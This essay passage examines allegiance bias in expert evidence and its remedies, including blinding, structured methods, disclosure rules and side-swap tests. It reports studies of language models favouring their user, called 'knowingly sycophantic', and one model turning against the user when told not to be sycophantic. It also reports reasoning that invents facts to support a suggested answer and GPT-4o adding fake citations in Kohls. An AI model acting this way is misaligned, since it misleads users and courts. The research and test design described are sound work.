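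OpenAI's norms don't close this gap. The customer is the chatbot's user, but the airline is its developer and has more authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue, but the underlying rule mentions only revenue for OpenAI and other model providers, not for the airline. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should not quietly apply a company's instructions in a way that misleads the customer, unless those instructions are marked confidential. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its chatbot to hide which model it runs on, and the approved response when a customer asks is to say it isn't sure.

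Most people who open a help page are looking for information, so it is hard to justify treating the chatbot as the airline's advocate. Holding it to an expert's standard would require it to give impartial opinions on claims against the airline. The airline would then probably block it from discussing claims, and customers would learn even less.

The task alone doesn't determine what an airline's chatbot owes a customer, because the customer isn't its client and nobody is arguing before a judge. The chatbot's duty also has to depend on what the customer believes about its loyalties. Under ABA Model Rule 4.3, a lawyer dealing with someone who has no lawyer must not imply that the lawyer is disinterested. A chatbot held to a similar rule would state the airline's refund terms accurately, make clear that it works for the airline, and suggest independent advice to anyone who wanted to know whether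 they had a claim.

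## Instructions, structured methods and blinding as remedies

The easiest remedy for a lean toward the client is to tell the assessor to correct it. Courts do this when they remind experts of their duty, and a lawyer can do the same with one line in a model's prompt. Other remedies require the assessor to follow a fixed method, or hide the client's identity from the assessor. To show that a remedy works, researchers must first produce a lean and then see whether the remedy shrinks it. Some of the experiments on people failed to produce a lean, so they could not show whether the remedy worked.

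### Asking experts to consider the other side

In three 2020 experiments by Sauerland and colleagues, students playing expert witnesses received a letter from the defence or the prosecution, then read an ambiguous file about a father accused of sexually abusing his daughter. Each letter emphasised the parts of the file that suited its sender. In all three, students on the defence side rated the allegations as less reliable than students on the prosecution side did. Arbiyah and colleagues give an effect size of 0.47 when describing this work in *The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims' statements*.

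Two of the experiments also tested a remedy. In one, the researchers asked some students to look for points for and against the reliability of the child's statement, and gave them a form for their notes. In the other, they asked some students to consider three specified scenarios. Neither remedy reduced the allegiance effect.

These students had already read the file before they got the instruction, so they may have made up their minds. Arbiyah and colleagues therefore gave the instruction before their students began reading. The students had to consider whether the abuse had happened or whether somebody's suggestions had led the child to believe it had, and to note evidence for and against as they read. In a first experiment with 150 students and no letters, this made no significant difference to the ratings. In the second, described earlier, the letters produced no lean, so there was none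 for the instruction to reduce.

Across the two experiments combined, students who had considered the scenarios rated the father's likelihood of guilt at 40.8 out of 100, against 45.4 for the others. None of the other ratings differed significantly. The published effect size is 0.127, although the reported averages and spreads imply about 0.25, which is still small. A lower guilt rating does not imply a smaller allegiance effect, because an instruction that made everyone five points more sceptical would help the defence but leave Δ unchanged.

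In Short's second experiment, all 38 participants read the defence's materials, and some also read a reminder of an expert witness's duties. The reminder did not reduce their lean towards the defence. But an experiment with groups this small would probably not detect even a medium-sized benefit, and the participants were laypeople, so the result is weak evidence about whether a declaration of independence affects professionals.

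Similar exercises have worked better against ordinary confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In one experiment that Arbiyah and colleagues review, people reading a murder file gave lower ratings of guilt after explaining why the suspect might be innocent. In another, reading about a second suspect made no difference by itself, but a pen-and-paper exercise did. In the exercise, people imagined that someone else was the killer and judged how well the police's findings fitted that story.

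In Babcock and colleagues' study, bargaining students nearly stopped favouring their own side after listing the weaknesses in their case, which required them to argue against a particular conclusion. Sauerland's students only had to look at both sides, which people can do while still finding more points for their own. This difference in instructions might explain the different results, but nobody has compared the two directly on the same file.

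### A matrix of competing hypotheses

Otzipka and Volbert tested a more demanding exercise, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Heuer developed for intelligence analysts. The analyst draws a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks how well each piece fits each explanation. The analyst deletes evidence that fits every explanation equally well, because it can't help to choose between them. The most likely explanation is the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour.

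The 159 participants were psychologists and psychology students who knew how German experts assess a witness's credibility; the researchers turned away 78 other people who failed questions about this. They randomly assigned each participant to act as an expert retained by the defence, the court or the "accessory prosecution", which represents the victim alongside the public prosecutor. They chose the accessory prosecution because Germans regard the public prosecutor as fairly neutral. Participants read a summary of a phone call and a letter setting out their side's view, or both sides' views if they worked for the court. They all then read the same deliberately ambiguous file about alleged child abuse.

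Of these participants, 86 used the matrix to compare three explanations for the child's account: that it was genuine, deliberately false, or the result of suggestion. They picked between three and 20 pieces of evidence and marked each as consistent, inconsistent or neutral for each explanation. The other 73 followed standard German practice, which since a 1999 ruling has required experts to consider alternative explanations and try to rule them out, but doesn't prescribe how. The experiment therefore compared a strict method with a looser version of the same idea.

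Participants rated the credibility of the allegations from 0 to 100 and named the evidence they found most compelling. The researchers scored that evidence from −1 (all favouring the defence) to +1 (all favouring the accessory prosecution).

| Method | Retaining party | Credibility rating | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard practice | Accessory prosecution | 27.6 | −0.66 |
| Standard practice | Court | 24.2 | −0.72 |
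| Standard practice | Defence | 21.5 | −0.80 |
| Matrix | Accessory prosecution | 26.8 | −0.71 |
| Matrix | Court | 31.6 | −0.78 |
| Matrix | Defence | 19.0 | −0.94 |

As mentioned earlier, evidence scores differed significantly by retaining party but credibility ratings did not. The two results are more similar than this suggests. The p-values were 0.047 and 0.060, on either side of the conventional 0.05 cut-off, and the effects were almost the same size. On the evidence score, the defence's experts differed from the accessory prosecution's by 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.37. Neither group differed significantly from the court's experts.

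The matrix did not narrow the gap in evidence scores between the two opposing sides, which was 0.14 under standard practice and 0.23 with the matrix. The increase could easily be due to chance, and Otzipka and Volbert treat it cautiously. Of the 31 defence experts who used the matrix, 26 named only evidence that favoured the defence.

The experiment was also too small to establish that the matrix is useless. The researchers had planned for at least 206 participants but couldn't recruit enough qualified people. The published averages and spreads imply a standard error of about 0.15 for the change in the gap, so the results are consistent with the matrix removing the lean completely or more than doubling it.

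There is still good reason to doubt the matrix, because the person filling it in chooses the rows, marks the cells and decides which evidence matters most, and can favour the client at every stage. The Static-99R, on which Murrie's psychologists differed less, fixes the items and the points for each. Structure probably reduces bias when it takes choices away from the expert, but the matrix mostly records the expert's choices.

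Acklin and Velasquez (2021), in *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, propose combining the two kinds of structure in insanity evaluations. The evaluator would use checklists and rating scales to collect and combine the evidence, then test the conclusion with a hypothesis matrix. They cite reviews in which structured methods predicted violence better than unstructured judgement. They illustrate the procedure with a single homicide case but do not test whether it reduces allegiance.

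### Experts who don't know who hired them

An expert who doesn't know which side is paying can't lean towards it. Robertson (2010), in *Blind Expertise*, built a proposal for American civil cases on this idea. It works as follows:

1. A party's lawyer tells an intermediary what expertise the case needs and supplies a file of the facts.
2. The intermediary chooses a qualified expert, for example at random from a list of experts it has already screened.
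3. The expert writes an opinion without knowing which side asked for it.
4. The party decides whether to use the opinion. If it is unfavourable, the party can keep it confidential and hire an expert in the usual way.

Choosing the expert at random deals with selection, and withholding the client's identity with drift. Robertson considers selection a serious problem even when lawyers consult only one expert, because they can usually predict what that expert will say. His later article, *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* (2014), cites a study in which only 21% of doctors who often testified about birth injuries split their work roughly evenly between claimants and defendants.

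A party that presents a blinded opinion must also disclose any other blinded opinions it obtained on the same question. Jonah Gelbach objected that a party might still consult a second expert if it expected jurors to discount the first one's unfavourable view. Robertson replied that the jurors would see both opinions and so wouldn't be misled. He also thought the party would usually do better to withhold the unfavourable opinion and hire an ordinary expert.

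Because a party can bury a bad opinion, the scheme relies on the opponent to commission a blinded opinion too. Robertson illustrates this with experts who are wrong 5% of the time. If each side consults one such expert and their errors are independent, the possible results are:

| Who receives a favourable blinded opinion | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only the side that is right | 0.95 × 0.95 | 90.25% |
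| Both sides | 0.95 × 0.05 | 4.75% |
| Neither side | 0.05 × 0.95 | 4.75% |
| Only the side that is wrong | 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.25% |

In Robertson's calculation, the court hears a blinded expert for the wrong side and none for the right side in only one case in 400. This assumes that the experts' errors are independent. If both sides consulted copies of the same model, and the copies always made the same mistakes, the figure would go back up to 5%. Blinding a model therefore gives much less protection against ordinary errors than the calculation suggests for people.

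Tests of the proposal have looked at jurors more than experts. In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial and found that blinded experts were more persuasive. Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, which promotes the idea, reports that they more than doubled the odds of a favourable verdict for either party. This gives lawyers a reason to use blinded experts, but the study didn't measure whether blinding changed what the experts concluded.

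AuntMinnie's *Study sounds alarm over integrity of expert readers' testimony* reports that Gitlin and colleagues asked six chest specialists to reread the asbestos X-rays mentioned earlier, which doctors working for claimants' lawyers had read as positive. PropertyCasualty360's *Asbestos Expert Testimony Doubted* (2004) reports that the original doctors had found possible asbestos damage in 95.9% of the 492 films, while the six specialists found abnormalities in 4.5%.

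Selection might explain a gap that large, though ordinary disagreement can't. The lawyers had picked the original doctors, and the researchers had picked films those doctors called positive. Wong and colleagues' randomised experiment avoided both problems and included a blinded group, but the other groups showed so little bias that blinding had little to remove.

The case for blinding rests mainly on logic, and it holds only if either side would give the expert the same file and that file contains no clues about the client.

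### Telling a model to ignore its user

Telling an expert to forget who hired them is, in effect, asking them to pretend they don't know. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips gave 1,001 adults the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and asked them to play as if they hadn't seen it. They pretended well enough to fool other people and needed about as many guesses as players who really hadn't seen the solution, but their play showed statistical traces of overacting.

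Christian and Mazor gave language models a similar task. They tried three instructions on the same disputes they had used to measure each model's lean towards its user. They told the model not to be sycophantic or biased towards the person asking, to ignore the fact that one of the parties was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know which party was the user. The table shows the average lean in logits, where a positive number means the model favoured the user.

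| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +16.1 | +9.3 |
| Ignore who the user is, or answer as if you didn't know | More than +11 | +2.5 to +6.6 |
| Don't be sycophantic | More than +11 | −5.9 |

Qwen kept at least two-thirds of its lean under every instruction. GPT-4.1 kept between about a quarter and 70% of its lean under the two instructions about ignorance. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic turned it against the user. Its lean became −5.94 logits, which means it would side with the opponent about 95% of the time in a dispute it would otherwise treat as evenly balanced. A lawyer who added this instruction as a precaution could get an overly pessimistic valuation, and the client might then settle for too little.

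A smaller average bias doesn't guarantee better answers, either. Christian and Mazor also gave the models decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. Without any instruction, GPT-4.1's answers differed by an average of 3.85 logits from those it gave when it didn't have this information. Telling it to ignore race and gender reduced its average bias but increased the difference to 4.64. When the researchers asked it what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender, its guesses differed from its actual blind answers by 9.24.

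Removing the information halfway through a conversation didn't solve the problem. The researchers gave the model the full description, then a version without race and gender, and told it to consider only the second. The average bias was no longer significant, but GPT-4.1's answers were still 7.25 logits away from its blind answers. A lawyer who wants a blind valuation should therefore put the redacted file in a new conversation.

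Asking a model to reason step by step helps more, but has a drawback. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' immediate answers with their answers after written reasoning, using questions that included a hint towards a particular answer, either from the user or from an authority such as a Stanford professor. On questions with a correct answer, OpenAI's o3-mini abandoned a correct answer for the user's suggestion 5.5% of the time when it answered immediately and 1.3% after reasoning. The rate fell from 38% to 8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but rose from 8% to 17% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

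The models followed hints more often when the question had no correct answer, as in moral dilemmas, and when the hint came from an authority. When reasoning led a model to the suggested answer, the text sometimes contained calculation errors, invented facts or one-sided arguments that made the answer look justified. This is a problem for expert evidence, where the reasoning is supposed to let others check the conclusion. Careful reasoning can make a slanted answer more convincing, as a completed hypothesis matrix can.

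All these models are at least a generation old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. But a user can't tell from a single answer whether an instruction has removed the lean, left it in place or reversed it.

### Asking a blinded copy

A fresh copy of a model can judge a dispute without knowing who the client is, whereas an expert who knows the client has to imagine what they would think if they didn't. Christian and Mazor hid the user's side from a fresh copy by replacing "my side" and "their side" with randomly lettered labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". They then showed the copy's verdict to the original model, which knew which party was the user, and let it make the final decision.

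GPT-4.1 accepted the blinded verdict in 79% of cases (83% when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't). Qwen also accepted favourable verdicts more often. The remaining lean was much smaller than under any of the instructions, but still statistically significant for both models.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", because they favoured the user even when they had an unbiased answer. This conclusion may be too strong, since a model that combined the copy's verdict with its own slanted view of the dispute would also accept favourable verdicts more often, without any separate decision to please the user. The acceptance rates are consistent with both explanations.

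The lean returned because the informed model gave the final answer. A lawyer can avoid this by reading the blinded copy's answer directly.

A person or a separate program should do the blinding, rather than the model itself. When the models could choose whether to consult a copy of themselves about a dispute, Qwen almost never did. GPT-4.1 did so roughly 20% to 70% of the time, depending on the instruction, but often left out information the copy needed. In the decisions about people, GPT-4.1 never explicitly mentioned race or gender to the copy, but when told to ignore them, it left gendered pronouns in a third of its requests.

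### A side-swap test, step by step

The same approach can measure whether a model leans towards a client in a legal file. A careful side-swap test has six steps:

1. Choose the question, the scale and the number of runs before seeing any results.
2. Replace the parties' names with random letters throughout the file. Swap the letters in half the runs, in case the model prefers one of them.
3. Tell the model that it works for one party in some runs and for the other party in an equal number, changing nothing else. Add a set of runs that doesn't mention a client.
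4. Put the claimant's documents first in half the runs and the insurer's first in the other half.
5. Repeat every version several times, using a new conversation with no stored memory each time.
6. Report the averages, the difference between them and the spread of all the runs.

Repeating a request matters even when the model's randomness setting is zero. Christian and Mazor found that GPT-4.1's probabilities still varied substantially between identical requests, so they averaged them over 50 calls.

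Suppose a law firm runs this test on the warehouse worker's file, asking how much of her capacity for work she has lost on the scale from 0 to 100. Three client conditions, two document orders and two sets of letters make 12 versions. The firm runs each 16 times, for a total of 192 runs. These are the average scores, which are invented:

| What the model knows | Claimant's documents first | Insurer's documents first | Average |
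|---|---|---|---|
| It works for the claimant | 34 | 38 | 36 |
| It works for the insurer | 27 | 31 | 29 |
| Nothing about the client | 28 | 32 | 30 |

The estimate of Δ is 36 − 29, or 7 points. If scores within each version have a standard deviation (σ) of 8 points, and there are 64 runs for each client (n), the standard error is

$$SE(\Delta) = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}} = 8\sqrt{\frac{2}{64}} \approx 1.4$$

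The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 4.2 to 9.8 points, so the model leans towards its client on this file. Compared with the runs with no client, working for the claimant raised the score by 6 points, while working for the insurer lowered it by only 1, which is well within the margin of error.

A quicker test could have badly mismeasured the lean. This model gives 4 extra points to whichever side's documents come last. If the firm had always put the client's documents last, it would have compared 38 with 27 and found a lean of 11 points. If it had always put them first, it would have compared 34 with 31 and found a lean of only 3. If it had run the model only once for each client, random variation alone would have hidden or reversed the 7-point lean about a quarter of the time.

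Miao and colleagues paid $1.68 for each of their analyses. At that rate, all 192 runs would cost about $320, which is affordable in a serious injury claim. Simple valuations should cost less.

The confidence interval covers only random variation on this file, with this model and this wording. A company that wants to claim its product is impartial needs to test many files and publish each result, not just the average. The test also can't establish that 30 is the right score.

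### Where blinding fails

Replacing the parties' names with "A" and "B" may not hide which one is the client. The file may contain a letter from the claimant's solicitor, an invoice from the insurer or documents that only one side would have. The question can also reveal the client, since someone who asks for the lowest figure the records could support is probably not acting for the injured worker.

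One way to check the redaction is to give a fresh copy of the model many redacted files, half from each side, and ask it to guess which side sent each one. If it is right much more than half the time, the redaction isn't working. A score near half is reassuring but not conclusive, because a detail might influence a valuation even if the model can't use it to identify the client.

Blinding also does not stop a party from choosing which documents the expert sees. In Robertson's scheme, the lawyer who wants the opinion supplies the facts. Civil Jury Project adds that the expert confirms having all the necessary information, but an expert may not know that something is missing. Suppose the worker's lawyer leaves out a video of her lifting boxes, and the insurer's lawyer leaves out a scan that shows nerve damage. Two perfectly blinded copies of a model could then return 40 and 20, the same scores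 as Dr Adler and Dr Brandt. Each copy would have given the same score no matter who sent the file, so Δ would be zero on both files, but the court would still face two partisan opinions.

A model can't draft a brief or negotiate a settlement without knowing who the client is. A law firm can still have a fresh copy of the model value the claim from a redacted file, then give the figure to the copy that does the drafting or negotiating. The firm should also send the figure to the client, without first asking the drafting or negotiating copy to approve it.

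## Disclosure, opposing evidence and neutral appointment

Even with blinding, each party chooses the documents and can keep only the results it likes. Courts have older safeguards against this. They can make a party reveal what it told its expert, let the opponent test the expert's opinion, or appoint an expert who works for neither side.

### What a party has to reveal

In England, an expert's report must state the substance of all material instructions, written or oral, on which it is based. Rule 35.10 of the Civil Procedure Rules removes privilege, the party's right to keep information from the other side, from those instructions. But the court won't order the party to hand over a particular letter, or let the opponent question the expert about the instructions, unless there are reasonable grounds to think the expert's account of them is inaccurate or incomplete.

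Rule 26 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a retained expert's report to set out the facts or data the expert considered. But since 2010 the rule has protected drafts of the report, and most communications between the expert and the client's lawyers, from disclosure. An opponent can still find out about the expert's pay and about anything the lawyers supplied that the expert considered as facts or data or relied on as assumptions. The drafters made the change so that lawyers and experts could work together without avoiding written notes or hiring a second, private set of experts.

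Neither the English rule nor Rule 26 would reliably lead to disclosure of the fifteen-minute meeting in Murrie's 2013 experiment. The lawyer's remarks were only slightly slanted, so an English expert might not regard them as material instructions. Rule 26 would protect them from disclosure except where they conveyed facts or assumptions.

A model's briefing leaves a better record, because it consists entirely of text or files that somebody could keep. The wording of the briefing also matters. Wilbur (2026), *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, gives an example from Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee that drafted the Ontario proposals. He says a prompt that asks an AI to compare someone's productivity with their colleagues' will produce a materially different answer from one that asks it to compare their *lack* of productivity.

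An opponent checking a model's answer would need the prompt, the model's version and settings, any stored memory, and the number of runs. The general rules on experts were not written with models in mind, so several entries in this table are interpretations of those rules rather than settled law.

| Material | Must an English party reveal it? | Must a party in a US federal court reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
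| A lawyer's prompt asking for arguments | No, it is privileged | No, it is the lawyer's "work product" (material prepared for litigation) |
| The same prompt, if the lawyer passes it to the expert | The substance, if it forms part of the material instructions | Only the facts, data and assumptions in it |
| The expert's own prompts and the model's version | Probably, if the expert relied on the output | Probably, as part of the basis for the opinion |
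| Runs the expert read and rejected | No express duty | Arguably, as data the expert considered |
| Runs the lawyer discarded before hiring the expert | No | No |

The last row is the biggest gap. If courts required only experts to disclose their runs, lawyers could run the AI themselves and pass on only the result they preferred. *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024) shows how American law might protect the runs they held back. Authors suing OpenAI over copyright had put examples of ChatGPT's output in their complaint. A federal judge in California made them reveal the prompts and account settings behind those examples, but protected the tests they had left out, because the lawyers' choice of questions reflected their opinions about the case.

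English judges have more leverage, since a party needs the court's permission to use expert evidence. In *Edwards-Tubb v JD Wetherspoon* (2011), an injured man obtained a report from one expert before suing, then relied on a different expert. The Court of Appeal allowed the second expert only on condition that he disclose the first expert's report. Similarly, a court could allow a report that relies on a model only on condition that the party disclose every run on the same question.

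Even disclosing only the number of runs and their spread would help. A judge who knew that an estimate of £1.19 million was the highest of 20, and how much the 20 varied, could roughly estimate their average. But the court would still have to take somebody's word that every run had been counted, because a lawyer could do undisclosed runs on another account. It would be safer for the parties to agree on the prompt and the number of runs before anyone starts.

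The draft Ontario rules are meant to encourage disclosure without overriding privilege. A judge could ask the party offering AI-generated evidence to identify the system, its training data, the inputs and the prompts, and to show that the output is valid and reliable. The party would not have to disclose its prompts, which might reveal its strategy, but Lauwers warns that "if you don't, we may not admit the evidence". The committee has sent its proposals to the province's Attorney General, and Lauwers expected revised text in November 2026.

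The Ontario committee is mainly concerned with unrepresentative data and unlawful discrimination. Bias towards the client is not among its main concerns, but the provision on prompts could expose it, and so comes closer than any of the other new rules to dealing with partiality. Responsibility falls on the party that offers the evidence.

### *Weber*, *Kohls* and the rules for experts who use AI

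*Matter of Weber* (2024) was a dispute over a family trust in Saratoga County, New York. A damages expert testified that he had checked his calculations with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. He couldn't remember what he had typed, and he couldn't say what sources Copilot used or how it worked.

The judge himself asked Copilot, on three court computers, what $250,000 invested in a particular index fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. He got three different answers, ranging from about $948,000 to just over $951,000. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the court should hold a hearing on whether it is reliable.

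The three answers differed by only about 0.3%, which would rarely matter in a damages claim. A more serious problem was that the expert couldn't reproduce his own work. The judge's experiment tested consistency and accuracy. To test for bias toward one side, he would also have had to vary which side Copilot was working for. Williams argues that trial judges shouldn't have to measure AI's reliability, and that the legal system needs independent evidence and specialists who can apply it.

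In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), opponents of a Minnesota law against election deepfakes asked a federal court to block it. The state's expert was Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. His sworn declaration cited two articles that did not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. He explained that OpenAI's GPT-4o had introduced the errors while he was drafting. The judge excluded the declaration and refused to accept a corrected one, saying that his citation of fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". She added that lawyers may now need to ask their witnesses whether they have used AI.

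*Kohls* concerned accuracy, too. If Hancock had cited only real articles, but GPT-4o had picked the ones that suited the state, checking the citations would have revealed nothing wrong. The case is clearer on responsibility, because Hancock had signed the declaration and so could not blame the model. The state lost its evidence.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales, under its Practice Note SC Gen 23, prohibits experts from using generative AI to draft or prepare the content of a report without first getting the court's permission. An expert who gets permission must identify the program and the parts of the report they used it for, and must attach a record of how they used it, including any prompts. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) notes that in New South Wales an affidavit must also state that AI did not generate its content.

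The restrictions in New South Wales are meant to ensure that evidence is reliable and comes from the witness, not to detect partiality. The attached prompts could still reveal that an expert named the client or asked for the lowest defensible figure. If the expert's wording was neutral, the prompts would not reveal a bias in the model itself, though the expert remains responsible for the opinion.

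England has been moving towards a lighter rule. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, set up a working group on AI in court documents. The group asked to extend its remit to experts' use of AI, and in February 2026 it proposed that experts explain how they had used AI to prepare their reports, according to Mondaq's *Civil Justice Council publishes consultation on use of AI*. Experts would not have to declare spell-checking, transcription or similar help.

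The Council treated advocacy differently. Its interim report proposed that a statement of case, the document that sets out a party's claim or defence, should need no declaration if a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for it. The Council thought AI would soon be so common in legal software that a declaration might just raise more questions and cause delay. This distinction resembles the one between an advocate and an expert.

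By late October the Civil Justice Council had recommended that the use of AI in witness statements and expert reports be declared to the court, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). It also wants a new practice direction, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The Council can only recommend one, but *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) describes a judge who has already given experts an instruction in line with the recommendation.

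An opponent who reads a declaration of AI use knows to start asking questions, but the declaration doesn't show whether the model favoured anyone. "I used AI to summarise the medical records" would be equally true of a balanced summary and a slanted one. The interim report warns that models reproduce biases in their training data and that these may be harder to spot than invented cases, but it does not discuss bias towards whoever is using the model.

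### Running the other side's model

A model's account of its own reasoning may be unreliable, so rerunning the model is more useful than questioning it. An opponent who has the file, the prompt and the same version of the model can run a side-swap test, which checks whether the model's conclusions change when it acts for the other party. But courts have often refused access even to software that is easier to understand.

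TrueAllele is a program that analyses DNA from crime scenes, including samples that mix several people's DNA. Its result is a likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{DNA evidence} \mid \text{the suspect contributed})}{P(\text{DNA evidence} \mid \text{the suspect did not contribute})}$$

A likelihood ratio of a million means that the evidence is a million times more probable if the suspect's DNA is in the sample than if it is not. Calculating the ratio involves many choices about how to process the data, and defendants have asked to see the source code that implements them. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, found 24 disputes over access to TrueAllele's code. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them.

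The defence in *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015) wanted TrueAllele's code for a hearing on whether the science was reliable, but a California appeal court refused. The court reasoned that the defence's expert already understood the method, which patents and articles described, and that published studies had tested it. Much of that evidence came from Mark Perlin, who had developed TrueAllele, had a financial interest in it and testified for the prosecution.

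A New Jersey appeal court reached the opposite result in *State v. Pickett* (2021), although both states apply the same basic test: whether the relevant scientists generally accept the method. The court noted that Perlin had written six of the seven validation studies presented to it, and that the seventh acknowledged his involvement. It would be circular to rely on a developer's evidence to refuse an independent examination that might rebut that evidence.

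The defence in *Pickett* could also point to FST, another DNA program that used the same general method. Experts who examined FST's code found that it left out some weakly informative parts of the DNA. The program's documentation did not disclose this choice, which overstated the likelihood of guilt. The experts could examine the code only because a federal court had ordered its release in an earlier case. Most defendants have no such example, so they must show why they need the code before they can see what is wrong with it, which Cen and colleagues call a "Catch-22".

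*Pickett* is the better model for a party's AI, since the party or its supplier will often hold most of the evidence about how the system behaves. But an opponent looking for an allegiance effect needs less access than the defendants in these cases did, because a side-swap test requires only permission to run the same system with a different client, not source code, model weights or training data. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another, such as supervised testing in place of access to the full code. A supplier's claim to trade secrets is therefore a weak reason to refuse a side-swap test, though it might justify keeping the results confidential or having a neutral person run the test.

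A party needs to see more than her own inputs and result. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant challenged a judge's use of COMPAS, a commercial program that had scored his risk of reoffending. The state's supreme court held that he had been treated fairly because he could check the information about him and dispute the scores, even though the formula was secret. It required future reports to include written warnings about the program's limits. An injured worker in the same position could correct her date of birth in the insurer's file, but she couldn't find out what score the model would have given if it had been acting for her.

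A party may also say that the model didn't decide anything. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a visa applicant wanted records from Chinook, software that displays applicants' details to immigration officers and offers standard reasons for refusal. The government described Chinook as a way of presenting information. The court accepted that the officer had made the decision and did not grant access to the officer's working notes. The Chinook spreadsheets no longer existed because officials deleted them every day.

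Courts should allow the test whenever the expert relied on the output, even though an accountant could make the same argument about a model that only summarised the client's records. A summary that omits an unfavourable contract can influence the accountant as much as a suggested figure would.

The opponent also needs access to the same version of the model. Developers update and withdraw models, and a lawsuit can outlast several versions. A rerun is also impossible if the party kept only the answer. Testing on the developer's own equipment has risks as well. The news organisations suing OpenAI spent more than 150 hours searching its training data on two virtual machines that OpenAI supplied, and then lost the programs and results stored on one of them. Each side blamed the other. A court that wants to keep a rerun possible should issue two orders at the start, requiring the party to preserve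 the prompts, files and settings, and the supplier to keep the version available until the case ends.

### Proposed Rule 707

US Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already requires an expert's reliance on AI to be sound. The law is less clear when a party offers AI output without an expert. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he writes that no federal rule squarely prevents such testimony.

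Proposed Rule 707 was meant to fill that gap. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explains that the version it released for comment in August 2025 applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. Some commenters thought there was not yet a problem to solve. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that prosecutors and other parties were already offering AI evidence without experts. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad.

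The committee rewrote the proposal in May 2026. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional cases, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests. But the committee decided not to publish the draft for comment and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn.

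Rule 707 is still a draft. U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), issued in August, includes changes to Evidence Rules 104 and 902 but not Rule 707. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule is needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* by LCJ, an advocacy group. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules. Even if they revive Rule 707, it could take years to come into effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it was more than three years away.

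The draft is about reliability. Its explanatory note lists factors for judges to consider, including whether the training data suit the case, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, what records it keeps or deletes, whether the output can be reproduced, and whether the opponent has access. A side-swap test needs these things, but the note doesn't mention checking whether the answer depends on the client. A model could have a low average error rate across thousands of files and still favor each client by a few points.

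The party offering the output would have to prove that it is reliable, which could be hard for a general-purpose model. According to the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find its method unproven unless an expert can show a low error rate. Researchers can measure the error rate for DNA analysis by testing samples from known people. They can't do the same for an estimate of how much working capacity the warehouse worker has lost, because there is no known correct figure to check it against.

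The committee was also worried about juries. An opponent can't cross-examine the output, so the note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume it is reliable because a machine produced it. The note also suggests that opponents could challenge the output by showing inconsistencies, which would presumably include a score of 36 for one client and 29 for the other on the same file.

### Opposing experts in one discussion

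Courts can also make the two sides' experts answer each other. In England, a judge may order them to write a joint statement before trial, as happened in *Jones v Kaney*. The statement gives their reasons for any disagreement. At trial, they may give concurrent evidence, or "hot-tubbing". The experts sit together, the judge takes them through the disputed points, and each comments on the other's answers before the lawyers ask their questions. Australian courts developed the practice, partly because they hoped experts would behave less like advocates in front of a colleague who could spot a weak argument.

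The hope is plausible, but the experimental evidence is against it. Perillo and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the Waters*, examined the effect of concurrent evidence on forensic experts working for the prosecution or the defence. Joint testimony left the gap between the two sides intact, with an effect size of 1.87. If the experts' judgements on each side follow bell curves of equal width, the chance that a randomly chosen prosecution expert is more favourable to the prosecution than a randomly chosen defence expert is

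$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.87}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.91$$

It would be 0.5 with no allegiance effect. The largest effect on psychopathy scores in Murrie's experiment, 0.85, corresponds to about 0.73, although effect sizes from different tasks aren't strictly comparable.

Experts who give concurrent evidence have formed an opinion and signed a report before they meet in court, so an hour's discussion is unlikely to remove their lean toward the side that hired them. It may still help the judge understand why they disagree, even if neither changes their mind.

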